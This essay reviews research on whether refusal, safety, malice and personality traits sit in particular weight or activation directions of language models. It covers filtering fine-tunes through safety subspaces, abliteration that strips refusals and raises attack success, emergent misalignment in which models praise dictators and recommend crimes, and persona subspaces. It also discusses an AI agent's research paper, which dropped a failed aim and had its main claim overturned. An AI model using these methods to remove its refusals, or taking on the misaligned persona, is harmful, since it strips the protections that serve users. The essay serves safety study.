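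Most experiments on toxicity and safety vectors support the claim that applying a vector changes a trait. Showing that the trait is stored in that vector's direction is much harder, because it requires evidence that nothing outside the direction would have the same effect.

### Filtering fine-tunes through alignment directions

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test, run on five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

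They took candidate safety directions from two weight differences. The first was the public aligned model minus its base model. The second, meant to be more specific to safety, was the base model fine-tuned on BeaverTails answers labelled safe, minus the original base model. Singular value decomposition then sorted each matrix's change into output directions, from strongest to weakest. With the strongest k directions as the columns of U, the projection UUᵀ gives the part of any later fine-tuning update that lies inside the candidate directions, and the rest lies outside them.

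They fine-tuned the safe models on 20,000 maths problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful answers. The share of each update's squared length inside the candidate directions grew in proportion to k, at the same rate for both updates, and random directions gave the same result. If the candidate directions were specific to safety, they should have contained a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update.

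The directions did differ in their effect on behaviour. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of an update inside the strongest alignment directions, the maths update improved maths more than an equally large random selection did. The harmful update also did more harm. They conclude that these are directions in which any change has a large effect, whatever its purpose. The advantage over random directions could be slight, though. For Llama 3.2, with three-quarters of the directions kept, the harmfulness score was 3.66 with the alignment directions and about 3.55 with random ones. (GPT-4o-mini gave each answer to AdvBench a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.)

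A third fine-tune, closer to the problem developers face, used training data that was 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. The researchers then tried to delete the harmful part of the update. As they removed more of the alignment directions, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing alignment directions reduced maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. The researchers found no single layer where filtering out the alignment directions worked better. The results were the same for a model given its safety training by direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

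The paper's detailed results for the mixed fine-tune carry a label that says they come from keeping the directions, although the text around them discusses removal. The scores rise with the share of directions, which fits the label. These are the figures with half of the directions kept:

| Model | Maths, before and after fine-tuning | Alignment half kept | Random half kept | Harm score, before and after | Alignment half kept | Random half kept |
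|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 47% to 60% | 55% | 52% to 53% | 1.55 to 2.16 | 1.80 | 1.63 to 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 61% to 73% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 to 1.99 | 1.69 | 1.57 to 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74% to 81% | 75% | 75% to 76% | 1.30 to 1.96 | 1.60 | 1.46 to 1.48 |

In all three models, the alignment directions preserved more of the harm than random directions did, and for the two larger models they made almost no difference to maths. This suggests that the harm may be slightly concentrated in the alignment directions, which the paper's conclusion doesn't mention. But the differences are small on a five-point scale, and half of the alignment directions preserved only 41% to 45% of the added harm, so the harm is clearly not confined to them.

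### Do safe and harmful updates share directions?

The alignment update might simply be the wrong place to look, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with each other. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning push refusals in opposite ways. If refusal had its own directions, both should change them, and maths training should not. For two sets of main directions, stored as the columns of A and B, they computed

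overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The overlap is 0 if two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set contains the other. Two pairs that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random pairs have an average overlap of 0.002.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. In the aligned models, the maths and harmful fine-tunes overlapped most, more than the harmful fine-tune and the alignment update did. In the models fine-tuned on safe answers, the maths and safety updates overlapped most.

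The maths and harmful fine-tunes both started from the same aligned model, so they may have changed similar weights whatever the data. That could explain the overlap between maths and harm, but it doesn't explain the overlap between maths and safety, which is harder to reconcile with a separate safety subspace.

However, this measure would almost certainly miss a single shared direction. If each update has 200 main directions and the two share one, the overlap rises by only 0.005. The experiment is good evidence that safety doesn't take up a large, separate part of the weight change, but it can't rule out one narrow direction that matters a lot for refusal.

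Ponkshe and colleagues ran a similar comparison on activations. They found that the activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to those from maths problems. The same objection applies to this comparison.

### One direction that controls refusal in Qwen

Ma and colleagues looked for something much narrower. In SkillSafe-Bench, they built their safety directions from public "abliterated" models. To abliterate a model, someone finds an activation direction associated with refusing, then edits the weight matrices so that they no longer write anything along it. If r is that direction, with length 1, and W is a weight matrix, the standard edit is

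edited W = W − rrᵀW

Suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and r is (1, 0). The edit sets the first row to zero, so the original matrix minus the edited one has rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Every output of this difference matrix lies along r, so its singular value decomposition recovers r.

When Ma and colleagues removed the strongest such direction from each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of static attacks rose from 20% to 64%. The model's score fell from 80% to 79% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and from 74% to 73% on MMLU. They say this confirms a genuine safety subspace that is largely separate from the model's capabilities.

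The result is good evidence that one direction can greatly change refusal while barely affecting maths and general knowledge, though these are only two of the things that such an edit could damage. Using the result as evidence that refusal is stored in that direction is nearly circular, because the direction came from a model that someone had edited to stop it refusing, and deleting it from the original model roughly repeats that edit. The attack success rate is close to the 61% average that the same study measured across its four merging methods after adding the uncensored model's whole weight change to Qwen.

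A better test is whether the direction also accounts for refusals lost in other ways. Ma and colleagues measured how much of the squared length of various task vectors lies inside their safety directions. Then they merged the vectors into Qwen, with and without the part inside those directions:

| Vector merged into Qwen | Share inside the safety directions | Attack success after merging | With that share removed |
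|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | – |
| Abliterated model used to find the directions | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Code specialist | 0.001 | 24% | – |
| Alpaca instructions | 0.034 | 28% | 29% |
| Model trained to stop refusing | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

The most important result is in the last row, for a model that other people had trained to comply rather than abliterated. It answered 63% of the harmful requests before the merge. Its weight change damaged Qwen's refusals as much as the abliterated model's did, but the share of the change inside the safety directions was about what would be expected by chance, and deleting that share did not help. In terms of the toy network, abliteration sets b to zero, while training seems to have changed a instead.

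The directions don't cover abliteration in general. In a survey of six public abliterated models, the overlap barely predicted how dangerous a model was, and the repair worked fully only when the vector came from the same abliteration recipe as the directions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their overlap score as a detector for that one recipe.

When the recipe matches, the repair works well. On Llama, removing the share inside the safety directions lowered the success rate of static attacks from 31% to 18% and of adaptive attacks from 34% to 16%, with no loss in maths performance. On Mistral, it restored the original static score, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 66% of the time because Mistral was already easy to attack before merging.

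### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly tested different things. Ponkshe and colleagues started with everything that alignment training had changed, which includes tone, answer format and willingness to follow instructions as well as refusal. The smallest share of directions they tried was 1%, or 40 directions in a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, and most of their tests used far more. They also applied the filter to the changes from a new fine-tune. Ma and colleagues started with an edit designed to affect only refusal, needed just one direction per layer, and deleted it from the finished model.

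Both results can therefore be true. A model may turn its recognition of harm into a refusal through one narrow route, which an edit can remove. Training can still weaken refusals by changing many other weights, including weights the model also uses for maths.

The alignment update was too broad, but that alone isn't a reason to dismiss the wider result. The update from safe BeaverTails answers was meant to be narrower, and it behaved the same way. It probably wasn't a pure refusal update either, since a base model trained on questions and answers also learns to answer questions. But the Alpaca row in the table suggests that a narrower direction wouldn't have made the filter work. Ordinary instruction data weakened Qwen's refusals a little, and deleting the refusal direction from the update restored none of the loss.

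This is also consistent with the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning makes models drift along a shared "reversion direction", because that direction was in the activations, not the weights.

### Malice learned from insecure code

Malice is a harder test than refusal because it is even less tied to any particular kind of request. In 2025, researchers found that a model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws may begin to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course, so the model isn't just learning to write bad code.

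A task vector made from code can therefore contain a trait that affects every topic. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that whether this happens can depend on the training method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 insecure coding examples, either with rank-32 LoRA or by updating all the weights, and used secure code as the control. They asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code and collected 3,200 answers per condition across four training runs.

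To examine the weights, they first computed a "persona direction", the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. Then they measured how much of each weight change writes along it, compared with chance:

enrichment = ‖pᵀΔW‖² / (‖ΔW‖² / d)

Here p is the unit-length persona direction, ΔW is the change to a weight matrix, and d is the number of dimensions. A random direction would give a value of 1.

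| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers | Enrichment along the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | 3.4% | 3.7 |
| LoRA, secure code | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | 0.3% | 1.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | 0.2% | 1.5 |

The one condition that produced clear misalignment also had the highest enrichment. Drake and Eberstadt take this as a sign that LoRA changes the model along a direction that already exists in it.

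Each of the model's layers outputs 5,120 numbers, so by chance a direction would account for one part in 5,120 of the weight change's squared length. An enrichment of 3.7 raises that share to only about 0.07%, and the rest of the change writes in other directions. The researchers also built a second persona direction without using any of their misaligned answers. Adding it to a model's activations also produced broad misalignment, but its enrichment was between 1.0 and 1.5 in every condition. They had predicted the same pattern as for the first direction, and they report that the prediction failed. So a direction can cause misalignment when added to the activations even if the weight change writes along it little more than chance would predict.

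In one training run, LoRA moved the activations themselves towards the persona (a cosine of +0.11), while full fine-tuning moved them away (−0.10). On a separate set of ordinary answers, both methods moved them away, full fine-tuning more strongly (−0.21, against −0.03 to −0.08 for LoRA at various ranks). Full fine-tuning had the more negative cosine in both comparisons, but the two methods moved the activations in opposite directions in only one, so that finding is less well supported.

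With LoRA, misalignment fell as the update's rank, the number of directions it can use, increased. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, while the models became somewhat more likely to write insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small update can't hold a dedicated solution for insecure code, so training makes the simpler change of shifting the model's general character, whereas a larger update has room to learn the narrow task by itself.

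The evidence for this explanation of why the same data can give a broad vector or a narrow one is limited. The rank comparison used one training run per rank, and the adapters with higher ranks also fitted the data better, so rank wasn't the only thing that changed. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights showed little misalignment at any rank. In one of five runs on the 32-billion version, LoRA training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than training on secure code. Full fine-tuning can also cause misalignment, as it did in about 22% of answers after training on openly bad medical advice.

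### Blocking the persona in the weights and in the activations

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares a block on the weights with a block on the activations as ways to prevent the trait from forming in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a small "persona subspace" for each of four subjects, and the four subspaces overlapped considerably.

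Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice under several restrictions, and an automatic judge rated its answers to unrelated questions:

| Restriction during training | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace removed from weight gradients | 26.7% | 26.6% |
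| Everything except the persona subspace removed from weight gradients | 26.7% | 11.5% |

Weight updates confined to the persona subspace still made the model misaligned in 11.5% of answers, so those directions can produce the trait. But training that excluded them produced just as much malice as ordinary training, so the trait can also arise without them.

Training can get round a block on the weights. For example, if no weight may change what it writes along the persona direction p, an early layer can still learn to write 0.5 more along another direction, q. If a later layer already turns each unit of q into two units of p, the activations then gain 1.0 along p. Removing p from the activations prevents this, whichever weights produced it. Nadaf did not trace the actual route, so this is only one way it could happen.

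The runs with blocked activations trained seven kinds of weight matrix, and those with blocked gradients trained only two, so each result is best compared with its own control. The activation block may also have removed more than malice. With that block, the model's score for giving bad advice on the trained subject fell from 0.902 to 0, whereas with the gradient block it was still 0.819. Nadaf accepts that the activation block might have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all. The score can't be used to check this, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result.

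Editing the weights after training worked no better. Nadaf took published misaligned fine-tunes and subtracted the persona component from their weight changes, which is task arithmetic with only the part of the vector thought to be relevant. This didn't reduce misalignment. The component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, so there was little to subtract.

In another attempt, Nadaf cleared the persona directions from the matrices that write to them. He then added the persona back to the activations in increasing amounts to measure how much it took to make the model misaligned. If the edit had removed the trait, it should have taken more than before, but it took exactly as much. When he extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the space he had cleared.

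These failures apply to weight directions copied from the activations. Nadaf also built eight directions from the weight changes of three misaligned fine-tunes. Preventing training from using them lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as blocking random directions did. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the statistical support was borderline (p = 0.052 when each prompt counts once). Blocking the eight directions also badly weakened the model's ability to play a capable villain on request, while blocking random directions did not. Some weight directions may therefore have a special connection to malice, but blocking them did not affect malice alone. Nadaf also cites a 2025 study by Arturi and colleagues in which different kinds of narrow bad training changed overlapping sets of weights.

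Nadaf trained four LoRA modules on bad data from four subjects and added these malice vectors together. The sum raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.6, which was less than three of the four modules did alone and less than the 128.2 for one model trained on all four subjects. If each module had simply moved the weights along a common malice direction, the sum should have moved them further. However, most of what this measure picks up is evidently something other than malice, since a model trained on harmless data from four subjects reached 115.2 although only 1% of its answers were misaligned.

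### Weight differences for personality traits

According to its summary, *Persona Cartography* (2026) trains low-rank modules that strengthen or weaken each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The project's researchers argue in a post that prompting and activation steering take little compute but are brittle, and that full training is too inflexible. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim) makes ordinary task vectors for personality traits and merges them to adjust a model's personality. Both projects aim to change traits, and neither needs the trait to be stored in the vector.

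*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* claims that language models store personas in subnetworks. Its method records which parts of a model are active for a given persona and masks the rest, leaving a smaller network that specialises in that persona. This would show that the remaining weights are enough to produce the persona, but other weights might be able to produce it too, as they could in Nadaf's experiments.

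An AI agent has also studied whether changes to the weights can separate, measure and control a model's personality traits. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could do original research. They gave it the research question behind *Persona Cartography* before that paper was public. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use.

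The agent fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and a Llama 3 model, to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. According to the review by the researchers who wrote the human paper, the agent reported that weight differences from separate training runs were more alike when the runs trained the same trait, and that different traits had little in common. The agent set out to show that traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but dropped this aim after an early test found no such effect. A later test against a rival steering method, with the same training budget, overturned its main claim. In the final version, weight differences controlled the traits no better than changes to activations did.

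The reviewers gave the paper 2 out of 6, a rejection. Several of their criticisms bear directly on whether traits have their own directions:

- The agent had picked the five traits by hand, and its results did not hold up when it went to ten. Its own automatic review called the choice "the friendliest possible case", because the traits were unlikely to overlap to begin with.
- It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on formal text will use more formal words, so the measure partly tests whether training happened.
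- The training texts were few, and the agent had written them itself or generated them with the model. The reviewers thought this was probably why it failed to produce emergent misalignment or reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored.
- It compared its trait directions only with random ones.

The reviewers weren't neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the paper and they had themselves answered the same question in their own way. But their last criticism applies to much of the work on trait vectors. Almost any two fine-tunes of one model will be more alike than random directions are, as the overlap between maths and harmful training showed. The reviewers wanted a comparison with a model fine-tuned on general instructions, to separate the similarity due to the trait from the similarity due to fine-tuning itself.
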